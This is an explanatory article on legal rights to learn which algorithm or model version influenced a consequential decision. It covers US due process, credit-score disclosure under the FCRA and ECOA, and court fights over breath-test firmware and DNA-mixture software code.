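# Legal rights to know which algorithm or model version shaped a consequential decision

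## What it means to identify the algorithm behind a decision

Banks, employers, landlords, courts and public agencies use software to help them decide who gets a loan, a job, a home, a benefit or parole. These are consequential decisions, meaning that they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Some laws entitle the person to know only that a computer took part, others to know the main reasons for the result, and a few to know the formula. A newer right concerns the model version, a fixed state of a system's code and learned parameters that can be distinguished from earlier and later states. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 statute, a person who receives an adverse result can ask for the version number of the system that influenced it.

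Researchers have measured how much the outputs of two versions of a model can differ for the same person. A right to know "the algorithm" is therefore ambiguous until someone defines the term.

### The parts of an automated decision

Suppose a lender uses a scoring program to handle loan applications. The result for an applicant depends on the input data, such as the number of late payments on file, and on the code that turns those data into a score. It also depends on the learned parameters, which are numerical weights that a machine-learning program derives from past cases. The model's configuration matters too. This includes the cut-off score, the group with which the program compares the applicant, the databases that supply the facts and, if the model works on text, the prompt. Finally, the result depends on the person who reads the output and acts on it or overrules it.

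The developer, which builds the system, usually controls the code and the parameters. The deployer, which uses the system to make decisions, often chooses the cut-off and supplies the data. Both can easily lack a full record of how a decision was made.

Each part can fail on its own. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on government decision systems, distinguishes among errors caused by bad training data, automated rules that do not match the law, inaccurate or irrelevant data about the individual, and a human who misreads a recommendation. It also points out that a probabilistic tool produces some wrong results even when nobody makes a mistake. A person who receives such a result may find no fault in any part.

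The same report describes a loan officer who is allowed to approve only applicants with scores above 580. If the officer refuses an applicant who scores 580, a human has formally made the decision, but Landau and colleagues treat it as effectively the algorithm's. The cutoff of 580, however, is part of the lending programme's rules, so even a complete description of the scoring model would not include it.

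A product name does not identify the model version a lender used, the cut-off it chose, the contents of the applicant's file or how closely the loan officer looked at it. A developer can retrain a model on newer data and sell it under the old name, and two lenders can license the same release but choose different cut-offs. Colorado's statute accounts for changes to a system over time. Its definition of a "material update" covers patches, releases and new versions, and lists software, model parameters and default settings separately. A version number is more precise than a name if the developer issues a new number with every change to the code or the parameters, but it still does not identify the deployer's settings.

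### A worked example

Let the lender's program use two facts about each applicant. Version 1 computes the score as

60 − 6 × late payments + 4 × years in the job

and version 2 changes the 6 to an 8. Applicants pass if they score at least 58. One applicant has two late payments and three years in the job. Version 1 gives 60 − 12 + 12 = 60, which is a pass. Version 2 gives 60 − 16 + 12 = 56, which is a refusal.

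| Applicant's record | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two late payments, three years in the job | 60, passes | 56, fails |
| One late payment, three years in the job | 66, passes | 64, passes |
| Two late payments, four years in the job | 64, passes | 60, passes |
| Two late payments, two years in the job | 56, fails | 52, fails |

The scores differ by two points for every late payment, so the versions always agree about applicants who have none. Among applicants with two late payments, the result depends on the version only for those with exactly three years in the job, counting in whole years. Anyone else with that payment record could learn which version was used and find that it made no difference to the outcome.

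Now suppose version 2 produced the refusal and the lender recorded one of the two late payments by mistake. With the record corrected, version 2 gives 60 − 8 + 12 = 64 and the applicant passes. This challenge can succeed without anybody knowing which version was used, but the applicant must know which facts went into the score, and the lender must run the score again.

*Contestability*, a set of lecture slides on the law by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes *Barry v. Lyon*, a 2016 federal appeals case. Michigan had refused Walter Barry welfare assistance because a database wrongly showed an outstanding felony warrant. Barry won the case, which involved software but no AI.

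If both late payments are real, the applicant has nothing to correct and can only complain about the rule. The same record would have passed under version 1, but only a comparison of the two versions shows this. The applicant can guess from the label "version 2" that a version 1 existed, but can't tell whether the developer raised the weight on late payments, lowered the weight on years in the job, or fixed a spelling mistake on a screen.

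Knowing the inputs and the score is also not enough to identify the algorithm. Version 2 would give the applicant a score of 56, but so would a program that kept the weight of 6 and lowered the starting figure from 60 to 56. If the lender had kept version 1 and raised the cut-off from 58 to 61, the applicant's score of 60 would also have failed.

The change may have been a good one. If late payments predict default more strongly than the developer first thought, 8 is the better weight and the applicant was unlucky in the timing. To argue that the change was bad, the applicant would need evidence from validation, which means testing whether a tool's outputs are accurate for the people and the purpose it serves.

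### Levels of disclosure

Laws and court cases on this subject differ mostly in how much they require the deployer or developer to reveal. Most fall into one of six levels of disclosure.

| What the person gets | In the lending example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| That a system was used | "We used automated scoring" | Asking for more, or for a human to look again |
| Its name | The product and its developer | Looking for published tests of the product, or other complaints about it |
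| Its version | "Version 2" | Asking what changed, and whether this version was the one the lender had approved |
| The inputs and main reasons | Two late payments, three years in the job; late payments lowered the score | Correcting a wrong entry |
| The rule itself | The formula with the 8 in it, and the cut-off of 58 | Arguing that the rule is wrong; comparing it with version 1, if the lender discloses that too |
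| The means to re-run the decision | Version 2, its settings and the original inputs, in working order | Checking that the stated rule really gives 56, and seeing what happens when an input changes |

A lender can disclose some of these levels without the others. It can give its main reasons without naming the software, or give a version number without any reasons. Anyone can work through a formula this short on paper, so having the rule is nearly the same as having the means to re-run it. But a printout of a model's several million parameters would be of little use to someone who could not run the model.

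One of the main recommendations Landau and colleagues make to government is that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when it is challenged, with the same inputs producing the same output. This requires version control and thorough records, including of the parameters. On this account, the version matters primarily for the agency's own record-keeping, whether or not the person affected ever sees the version number.

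### Due process

In the United States, a person facing a government decision can claim some of this information under the Constitution. Due process requires the government to give fair notice and a fair hearing before taking away liberty, property or a benefit. Most of the framework comes from two Supreme Court cases about benefits, both decided long before public offices used machine learning.

In the late 1960s, before New York City stopped a person's welfare payments, a caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and send in a written statement, but could not appear before that official, give evidence in person or question witnesses. The city offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, Justice Brennan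 (1970) held for the Court that this violated due process, because an eligible person with no other resources could lose the means to live while waiting, and that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped payments.

Brennan required timely notice that gave the reasons for the proposed termination. The Court accepted the content of New York's notices because the letter and the conversation with the caseworker together conveyed the legal and factual grounds. The deciding official must also rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state the reasons and indicate that evidence, but need not write a full opinion. Bellovin points to another principle in the opinion, taken from an earlier case, that when a serious injury to an individual depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the individual can show it is untrue.

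Brennan had in mind challenges to "incorrect or misleading factual premises" and to the "misapplication of rules or policies to the facts". If a benefits office used the formula from the worked example, the mistaken late payment would clearly be an incorrect factual premise. The weight of 8 is harder to classify, because the program applied its rule exactly as written. The complaint is that the rule is a bad one, or that it departs from the law it is supposed to carry out. Landau and colleagues address part of this difficulty by arguing that if the legal standard is "medical necessity", a person must be free to raise facts that bear on it and that the program never considered. A claimant can do that without knowing which version of the program was used.

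Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the ruling's required procedures imposed an expense on governments already burdened by constantly changing welfare lists. Six years later, the Court made cost an explicit part of the test.

That case concerned a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter, with reasons, that it thought his disability had ended. He answered in writing. The agency kept to its view, the payments stopped, and he sued for a hearing before any cut-off. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much process the Constitution demands:

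1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedures, and the probable value, if any, of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court thought the hardship was typically smaller than in the welfare case, even though a wrongly refused claimant could wait more than a year for a final decision. The question was mainly medical, and Powell considered doctors' written reports fairly reliable evidence. Claimants could also review the evidence in their files and reply to it before payments stopped.

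In these terms, a request for the model version seeks an additional safeguard, and a court would ask how many errors it would prevent and at what cost. Supplying a version label costs almost nothing, but keeping every past version in working order, with its settings and data, costs much more. Powell added that the rules should follow the risk of error in most cases, not in rare exceptions. That could hurt a claimant if a new version changes the result for only a narrow band of people, as in the worked example, and help one if it changes the result for thousands.

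None of this binds a private lender. *Fourteenth Amendment* (Government Publishing Office, 2022), a chapter of an official commentary on the Constitution, explains that the amendment limits the conduct of governments, not private parties, and that the same restriction applies to due process. The distinction can be less clear when a private party works closely with the state. But an ordinary applicant rejected by a bank or an employer has to find a right in a statute.

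### Challenging a decision when the rule is secret

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Landau and colleagues argue that this takes more than transparency or an explanation, because the person must also be able to understand the notice, take time off work and find a lawyer. They note that low-income people struggle to contest benefit cuts even when no advanced software is involved. Bellovin describes access to source code (a program's human-readable instructions) as "not sufficient, though it may be necessary", because a challenger would also need at least the training data, which may contain other people's private information.

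The usual objection to disclosing the rule is that it is a trade secret. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a section of the federal law on trade-secret theft, covers formulas, programs and codes, among many other things, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. The weight of 8 might well qualify, but the label "version 2" alone seems much less likely to, since a competitor could do little with it.

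Under the same section, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. Two applicants who had been in their jobs equally long but differed by one late payment could compare their scores, find an eight-point gap, and so lawfully discover the weight given to a late payment. This would be harder with a model that has hundreds of interacting inputs.

A person who sues gets a stronger tool in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. In the federal courts, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The factors in proportionality include the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the burden of producing the material and each side's access to the relevant information. The last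 factor should favour an applicant who faces a company holding all the records. But Reagan (2012) writes in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for federal judges, that a party has a presumptive right to material information only if it knows how to ask for it. Somebody who does not know that a scoring system exists will not ask for its change log, and may never have sued.

Secrecy does not necessarily defeat a request. A court can issue a protective order, which lets a party see confidential material but limits who else may see it and how the party may use it. The party seeking the order must show good cause, which Reagan stresses means a specific and serious injury. If the material is a trade secret, the order sometimes lets only the lawyers see it. In the lending case, the applicant's lawyer could then study the 8 but the applicant could not, even though the applicant is the one who knows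 whether the late payments happened.

Every law and case on this subject raises two questions. The first is whether a person needs to know the exact version to receive due process or to contest the decision effectively. The second is whether knowing the version is enough, or whether the person also needs the inputs, the rule, the configuration or a way to run the decision again.

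## Credit scores: the first duty to disclose a score and its source, 1970 to 2026

When a private lender refuses someone credit, that person has no due process claim, but US statutes have given such applicants a right to some information since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed that year, governs consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people's borrowing, and the lenders that use those files. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other traits, and later amendments and rules under that Act require them to give reasons for adverse decisions. Borrowers receive most of this information in an adverse action notice, which US credit law requires when a lender refuses an application or worsens the terms.

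### How the score got into the notice

The 1970 Act let people learn the "nature and substance" of what an agency held on them. In 1996, Congress widened this to all the information in the file but exempted credit scores, according to the amendment history of section 609 of the Act (*Disclosures to consumers* in the U.S. Code). A borrower could therefore see every late payment on record but not the score a company had computed from them.

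In 2003 Congress added section 609(f), which lets anyone ask an agency for a credit score, for a reasonable fee. The agency must supply:

1. the current score, or the most recent one it calculated;
2. the lowest and highest scores that the model can give;
3. the main factors that lowered the score, at most four and in order of importance, plus the number of recent inquiries if that is a further key factor;
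4. the date on which the score was created;
5. the name of whoever provided the score or the credit file behind it.

The agency must also warn that the lender may use different information and a different scoring model. Congress evidently knew that people might see a score from a model their lender didn't use, but it required this warning rather than the name of the lender's model. If another company developed the score, the agency must give that company's name, address and website, but need not explain the score or process a dispute about it. The Act comes no closer than this to identifying an algorithm, and the developer's name may not identify the model, since one developer can have dozens.

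The 2003 amendments also voided any contract term that bars a lender or agency from disclosing a credit score, but they contain no similar rule about disclosing the model that produced the score.

People still had to ask for the score, and the one they got might not be the one the lender had used. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* (2010), a refusal notice had to give the agency's name and address, but not a score. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, dealt with both problems by requiring lenders, from July 2011, to include the score they used in the notice, along with items 2 to 5 above.

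### What a refused borrower learns

If a bank turns down an application partly because of a credit report, section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (*Requirements on users of consumer reports* in the current U.S. Code) requires the bank to tell the applicant and disclose any credit score it used. The bank must also name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The notice must mention the applicant's rights to a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors in it with the agency.

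The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires the lender to give its own reasons. The lender has 30 days after the application is complete to tell the applicant its decision. It can give its reasons then, or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them and that it will supply them within 30 days of the request. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to state that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the text reproduced by BankersOnline.

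The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over these rules in 2011, publishes an official commentary on them. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor such as "age of automobile" has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If a program and a loan officer both assess applications, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, which gives the applicant some idea of whether the software or the officer was responsible.

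The score's key factors and the lender's reasons can overlap, but a lender may refuse someone with a good score because of low income. The notice must therefore contain both.

### Which scores the duty leaves out

The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB took over, explained the new score disclosure duty in the Federal Register (2011). If a credit score played even a minor role in a refusal, the lender must disclose it. A lender that used several scores needs to disclose only one, even if it averaged them.

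Lenders often do not have to disclose scores they build themselves. Under the Board's interpretation, such a score counts as a "credit score" only if all its inputs come from a consumer reporting agency. The formula in the worked example adds points for years in the job. If the lender took the number of years from the application form, it would not have to disclose the score of 56 to the refused applicant, but it would still have to give reasons such as "late payments".

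Neither Act requires the notice to include the model's name or version. The CFPB's sample refusal notice has spaces for the score, date, range and key factors. The range is a weak clue to the model, since different developers can use the same range for their scores.

In 2011 consumer advocates asked regulators to add an explanation to the notices sent to people who get credit on worse terms than others. It would have said that nobody has a single credit score, and that the number can vary with the agency, the model's provider and the type of loan. The Federal Reserve Board and Federal Trade Commission declined in *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* (2011) because the addition might cause "information overload". The advocates had asked only for this general explanation, not for the name of the model used.

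The Board had a similar worry about disclosing several scores to one person, but it acknowledged that a study Congress had ordered from the CFPB might give it reason to reconsider.

### The 2012 study of competing scores

Congress wanted to know whether borrowers suffered when they bought one score and lenders bought another. The CFPB (2011) had already pointed out that the two scores might differ because the lender used a different model or credit reporting agency, or because the borrower's file had changed in the meantime. The CFPB's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) isolated the effect of using a different model.

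Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three large national agencies, each drew a random sample of 200,000 credit files and supplied five scores for every file. Three came from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the dominant developer: one general score, one for car loans and one for credit cards. The fourth was VantageScore 1.0, from a company the three agencies set up together. The fifth was the agency's own "educational" score, sold mainly to consumers. Each set of five scores was based on a single file, so any differences between them came from the models.

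FICO and VantageScore used different scales, so the Bureau ranked everyone by percentile under each model. It then sorted people into four bands of credit quality, with boundaries at 620, 680 and 740 for FICO and educational scores and at the matching percentiles for VantageScore.

| Scores compared | Same band | One band apart | Two or more bands apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO and educational | 80% | 19% | 1% |
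| Educational and VantageScore | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| FICO and VantageScore | 73% | 24% | 3% |

The last row is the most relevant to a right to know the model because lenders bought both of those scores. With the same records, about 27% of people would have been in a different band if the lender had bought the other score.

A person whose band changes from one score to another would not necessarily be refused credit. The Bureau also published the share of people in each combination of bands, and adding up those rounded figures shows how many people the two scores placed on opposite sides of each boundary. FICO and VantageScore did so for about 7% of people at the lowest boundary, 9% at the middle one and 12% at the highest. The lowest boundary mattered a great deal in practice because Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, generally would not buy one if the borrower's FICO score was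 under 620.

The models' rankings differed most for people with good scores, whom lenders were least likely to refuse. The correlation between FICO and VantageScore rankings was 0.77 below the median and 0.52 above it. The Bureau explained that a 1% risk of default is harder to tell from a 2% risk than a 10% risk is from a 20% risk. The choice of model changed results for individuals much more than for groups, and the Bureau found no sign that any model systematically favoured or penalised people by age or by the income or racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

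The four bands only approximate what lenders do, and the study did not follow any real applications. It also compared rival products, not successive versions of one product. TransUnion supplied FICO Classic 2004 although FICO's newest model was FICO 08, and the Bureau published results for VantageScore 1.0 almost two years after version 2.0 went on sale. FICO's specialised scores tracked its general score so closely that the Bureau left them out of the comparisons. That similarity suggests that models from one developer differ less than models from competitors, but it is only indirect evidence about old and new versions.

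Lenders used several generations of scoring models at once. The Bureau counted more than 49 FICO models in 2012 and noted that lenders kept buying earlier versions after FICO 08 came out. FICO and VantageScore have since released newer models, including FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, while older ones remain in use. VantageScore's newer models have adopted the 300–850 range typical of FICO, so readers can no longer tell the two brands apart by the range on a notice.

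### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

As lenders adopted machine learning, some used models so complex that it was hard to tell which factors had led to a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex the algorithm. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned them against choosing a reason from its sample form if that reason did not match the real one.

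The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. A summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), quotes the Bureau's notice as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

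The withdrawn circulars interpreted rules that remain in force, so borrowers lost less than the withdrawal might suggest. Under the official commentary, lenders must still give the actual reasons, with no exception for complex models. The point about sample forms is covered by an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile last checked for changes in August 2026. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick "insufficient credit references" as the nearest option. But the Bureau's explicit statement that these rules apply in full to machine learning is gone, and a lender could now try to dispute that they do.

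The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes, none of them to refusal notices. One change makes knowledge of the model less useful to borrowers, because the Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Evidence that version 2 of a model refused many more women than version 1 could have supported a disparate impact claim.

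### Reasons or the model's name

There is a good case for giving borrowers reasons and a right of correction instead of the model's name. A reason such as "late payments" directs them to an entry in their free credit report, which they can dispute if it is wrong. The CFPB's 2012 study gave much the same advice, because a false entry can hurt a person under any scoring model. A model name such as "FICO 08" gives borrowers nothing to correct and may not mean much to them. A U.S. House committee report cites a 2011 survey in which half of consumers did not know that a credit score indicates the risk of not repaying.

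The main objection is that borrowers have to trust the reasons lenders give them. The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to choose those reasons in several ways. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

In the worked example, version 2 gave the refused applicant −16 points for late payments and +12 for years in the job. If people who only just passed averaged −8 and +8, the applicant falls short of them only on late payments. If all applicants averaged −4 and +20, the applicant falls short of that average by 12 points on late payments and 8 on years in the job, and the lender may list both. A notice based on either comparison would comply. The applicant cannot check the notice without the weights and the averages. The lender may not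 have checked it either, because the Board allowed lenders that buy a score to rely on the agency's list of key factors.

The objection is sound, but it supports disclosing the rule, since a version label doesn't reveal the weights or averages. The version matters more to a regulator or an expert witness who can obtain the weights, because they could misjudge whether the notice's reasons were accurate if they tested them against version 1.

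Knowing which model produced a score could also help a borrower choose a lender. Someone whose FICO score fell just below one lender's cut-off might do better with a lender that uses VantageScore. For the roughly 7% of people whose scores from the two models fell on opposite sides of the lowest boundary, that choice could decide whether they got a loan.

Borrowers can have the agency correct their file, but section 615(a) does not require the lender to score the application again afterward. A borrower who reapplies and is denied again will have two notices with two scores, and the lender does not have to disclose in either notice whether it changed models in between.

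## Breath-test and DNA software: courts examine particular versions, 2005 to 2026

A bank can change its scoring model without telling the people it refuses. Prosecutors who rely on software are more constrained, because due process applies to them and defendants can demand much of the evidence before trial. Since 2005, defence lawyers have asked for the code inside breath-testing machines and DNA programs. Where judges agreed, experts examined a particular version, and some of the resulting rulings applied only to that version.

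### Firmware 3.11 in New Jersey

In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more is guilty of driving while intoxicated, so a machine's reading can be enough to convict. The state began replacing its old breathalysers with Draeger's Alcotest 7110, and in 2003 a trial judge found the new machine reliable in *State v. Foley*. The machine then ran version 3.8 of its firmware, or built-in software, according to the blog post *alcotest breath machine* (2008). Draeger later worked with the state police to revise the firmware.

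When twenty drivers challenged their results, prosecutors asked the trial court to apply the 2003 finding to every pending case. The judge refused in 2005, noting that no appellate court had examined the machine and that the *Foley* judge had wanted changes to the firmware. The dispute ended with the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Chun* (2008).

Draeger at first refused to disclose the source code on any terms. Michael Patrick King, the retired judge who heard the evidence, concluded that he could count this refusal against Draeger's machine, but still found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in 2007 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a review of the code. The review was limited to whether versions 3.8 and 3.11 reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. Draeger and the drivers each hired a software firm, and the firms reached different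 conclusions.

The court held that version 3.11 was generally reliable, subject to conditions. Its opinion dealt with five features of the firmware:

| Feature of version 3.11 | Effect | The court's response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled tolerance | Accepted two breath samples whose readings were too far apart, without asking for another | Recheck old reports and exclude those outside the proper range |
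| Buffer overflow | After three samples, could miss the lowest reading and report the next lowest | Recalculate old results; fix the code |
| Disabled error detection | Machine might freeze instead of shutting down after a serious fault | Switch detection back on; old results stand |
| Fuel-cell correction | Raised some readings slightly to make up for an ageing sensor | Keep it, but recalibrate twice a year |
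| Weighted averaging | Gave more weight to the air from deepest in the lungs | Keep it |

The tolerance setting can determine whether a breath-test report is admissible. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. In one of the court's examples, a driver's first breath gives readings of 0.089 and 0.080, and the second gives 0.091 and 0.084, for a mean of 0.086. The court allowed a margin of 0.005 or 5% of the mean, whichever is larger, so all four readings had to lie between 0.081 and 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside that range, which makes the report inadmissible as proof that the driver was over the limit. With a margin of 0.010, the range would be 0.076 to 0.096, and all four readings would pass. The machine reports the lowest acceptable reading, which would then be 0.08, and the driver would be guilty.

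The buffer overflow was a programming mistake. Three breaths produce six readings, but the firmware's buffer had room for only four. Each printout still listed all six correctly, so prosecutors could use a formula to calculate the right result without running the machine again.

The two software firms examined the right version's source code but missed the fuel-cell correction, an algorithm that changed some of the readings. Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, revealed it near the end of his testimony. The court considered the correction harmless, partly because the machine had measured solutions of known strength accurately. Still, the firms' failure to notice it is a reason not to treat access to the code as sufficient.

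The court expected judges to soon see reports from machines running different versions, so it ordered that future firmware print its version number on every report. This order came eighteen years before Colorado's statute. Only the manufacturer could alter the firmware, and the state had to notify the public and the state bar association of each revision. The notice had to identify the changes specifically enough to satisfy due process, and a generic announcement of a revision was not enough. A lawyer with the version number and this notice can investigate specific changes, unlike one who has only the bare "version 2" in the lending example.

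Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that in 2013 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected a challenge from lawyers for twenty people, who argued that the state had not made the ordered software revisions. Defendants later contested results from a replacement machine, the Alcotest 9510. That litigation reached the court in 2023, and the court eventually dismissed it.

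### Minnesota's different answer

Drivers in Minnesota fought for six years over the source code of another machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN (Denning 2013, *Breath Tests*). Dale Underdahl, one of the first, asked for the complete code "currently in use" in the state. Trial judges ordered the state to produce the code for Underdahl and another driver, Timothy Brunner, and the Minnesota Supreme Court considered both cases in 2009. It ruled against Underdahl, who had not explained how the code could help his defence. Brunner won after submitting supporting material that included a report on defects in New Jersey's machine. Disclosure in New Jersey thus helped a Minnesota defendant explain why he needed code he had not seen.

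After the state disclosed the code, challenges came from across Minnesota, and a single judge heard them together. The Minnesota Supreme Court (2012) held that numerical readings were reliable and that drivers could not raise the alleged code defects again at their own trials. But when a machine running software version 75-0240 reported a "deficient sample", meaning the driver had not blown enough air, prosecutors needed other evidence to support that report. The decision sent more than 4,000 cases back to the trial courts, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *Court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012).

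New Jersey's court made prosecutors check individual reports for known faults, while Minnesota's decided for all drivers at once whether the results were reliable. Minnesota's approach avoided thousands of repeated hearings, but three justices dissented. According to a dissent in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters*, nobody disputed that mobile phones could affect the results if they were close enough to the machine. A defect might therefore affect one driver's test even if it made no difference in most.

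The Minnesota ruling made the software version largely irrelevant for drivers with a numerical result, but the version could still determine whether a "deficient sample" report was admissible. Drivers with such a report needed to know that their machine ran version 75-0240 to invoke the ruling.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

A breath-test machine at least has a known solution to measure itself against. DNA software deals with a harder problem, because a swab from a gun or a door handle may contain traces from several people. The program compares two explanations of the sample and produces a likelihood ratio:

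likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one location on the genome, the laboratory finds four variants, which it labels 11, 12, 13 and 14. Everyone has two copies of the location, one from each parent. The victim has 11 and 12, so the other person must have 13 and 14. The suspect also has 13 and 14.

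If the suspect contributed, the results have a probability of 1. Suppose variant 13 makes up 10% of the copies in the population and variant 14 makes up 20%. The chance that an unrelated person has both is 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04, where the 2 allows for inheriting either variant from either parent. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25.

The program multiplies the ratios from different locations if it can treat them as independent. If the first location gives 25 and the second gives 10, the total is 250. A third location with a ratio of 0.2, which is evidence that the suspect did not contribute, would lower the total to 50. The results would then be 50 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if a stranger did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on everything else known about the case, so they are not necessarily 50 to 1.

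The arithmetic is rarely this simple for real samples. When there is very little DNA, some variants go undetected and stray ones can appear, so the program has to estimate how often this happens. It may also have to estimate how many people contributed and how much DNA each left. Programs that do this, known as probabilistic genotyping software, can produce different likelihood ratios from the same sample if their assumptions differ. Discarding data can also change the ratio. If the program in the example ignored the third location, it would report 250 instead of 50.

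### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program for analysing DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. For more than five years, courts refused defence requests for expert review of the program, even under a protective order, while prosecutors used its results in over 1,300 cases. In 2016 the judge in the federal case *United States v. Johnson* allowed the first review.

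The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded some data. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, which describes the research that followed, this contradicted the method the laboratory had presented in testimony, in journals and at conferences. The function removed a location from the calculation if the variants found there in the sample together made up at least 97% of the copies in a population. Such a location usually provides little evidence of who contributed to the sample. But it can be evidence of innocence if the suspect has one of the few variants missing from the sample.

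*The Right To Confront Your Accuser* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) found that the function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%), and that the change skewed results towards falsely including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The study measured changes in the program's output, not wrongful convictions, and a somewhat higher ratio might make no difference to a jury that has strong evidence of other kinds.

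The laboratory changed the program after validating it. It maintained that the change was minor and left the underlying method intact, so it saw no need to validate the program again from the beginning. The defence argued that the published validation described a program the laboratory no longer used. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) also studied these changes in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* and emphasised how much seemingly minor code changes can matter.

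Not every edit calls for a new validation study, as the laboratory said, but someone has to test whether a change affects the results. Nobody outside the laboratory could test this change because they did not know about the function.

If the validation study and each case report had named the software version, a defence lawyer could have spotted the mismatch without reading any code, provided the laboratory had issued a new number for a change it considered minor. The mismatch would only have been a reason to look further, because working out what the function did took an expert with the source code. In 2017 the federal judge made the code public after ProPublica, a news organisation, asked for its release, according to Engadget's *New York City ordered to share code for DNA evidence software*.

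### Trade secrets: *Chubbs* and *Pickett*

Unlike a city laboratory, the private companies that sell most of the competing programs have commercial rivals, and they describe their source code as a trade secret. Companies have made the same argument about the scores that judges see at sentencing. Appeals courts in California and New Jersey reached opposite results over TrueAllele, a DNA program made by Cybergenetics.

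In California, prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977 and relied on TrueAllele's analysis of the DNA. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the source code under a protective order. When TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, refused, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed this in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). State law gives owners of trade secrets a privilege to withhold them from a court case, and the appeals court held that Chubbs could overcome it only by showing specifically why the code was necessary to his defence. It found that he had not done so, because experts could assess the program from published validation studies and an account of its method.

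This is difficult for defendants because an expert who has not seen the code can explain in general why it might contain errors, but will find it hard to describe a particular one. In the New York case, for example, nobody could have asked for the data-dropping function by name.

The New Jersey case began with a shooting that killed one person and injured a ten-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that traditional DNA analysis could not interpret samples from two guns and a ski mask, but that TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to one of the guns and the mask. Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for its results to go before a jury. The program's developer, Cybergenetics, had offered an inspection under strict conditions, including that notes be handwritten and that a breach of confidentiality carry liability of one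 million dollars. The trial judge denied the defence request for the code.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. If prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind, the defence can examine the source code under a suitable protective order, provided that it shows a "particularized need". A judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
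2. how specific the request is;
3. what means exist to protect the company's intellectual property, such as a protective order;
4. any other relevant factors in the particular case.

Both courts required the defence to justify its request, but New Jersey's standard was easier to meet. Besides the code, the defence there could obtain testing and design records, bug reports and change logs, which might show whether the developer had validated the version used in the case or an earlier one. The judges thought validation studies could not replace independent review of the code when a person's liberty was at stake.

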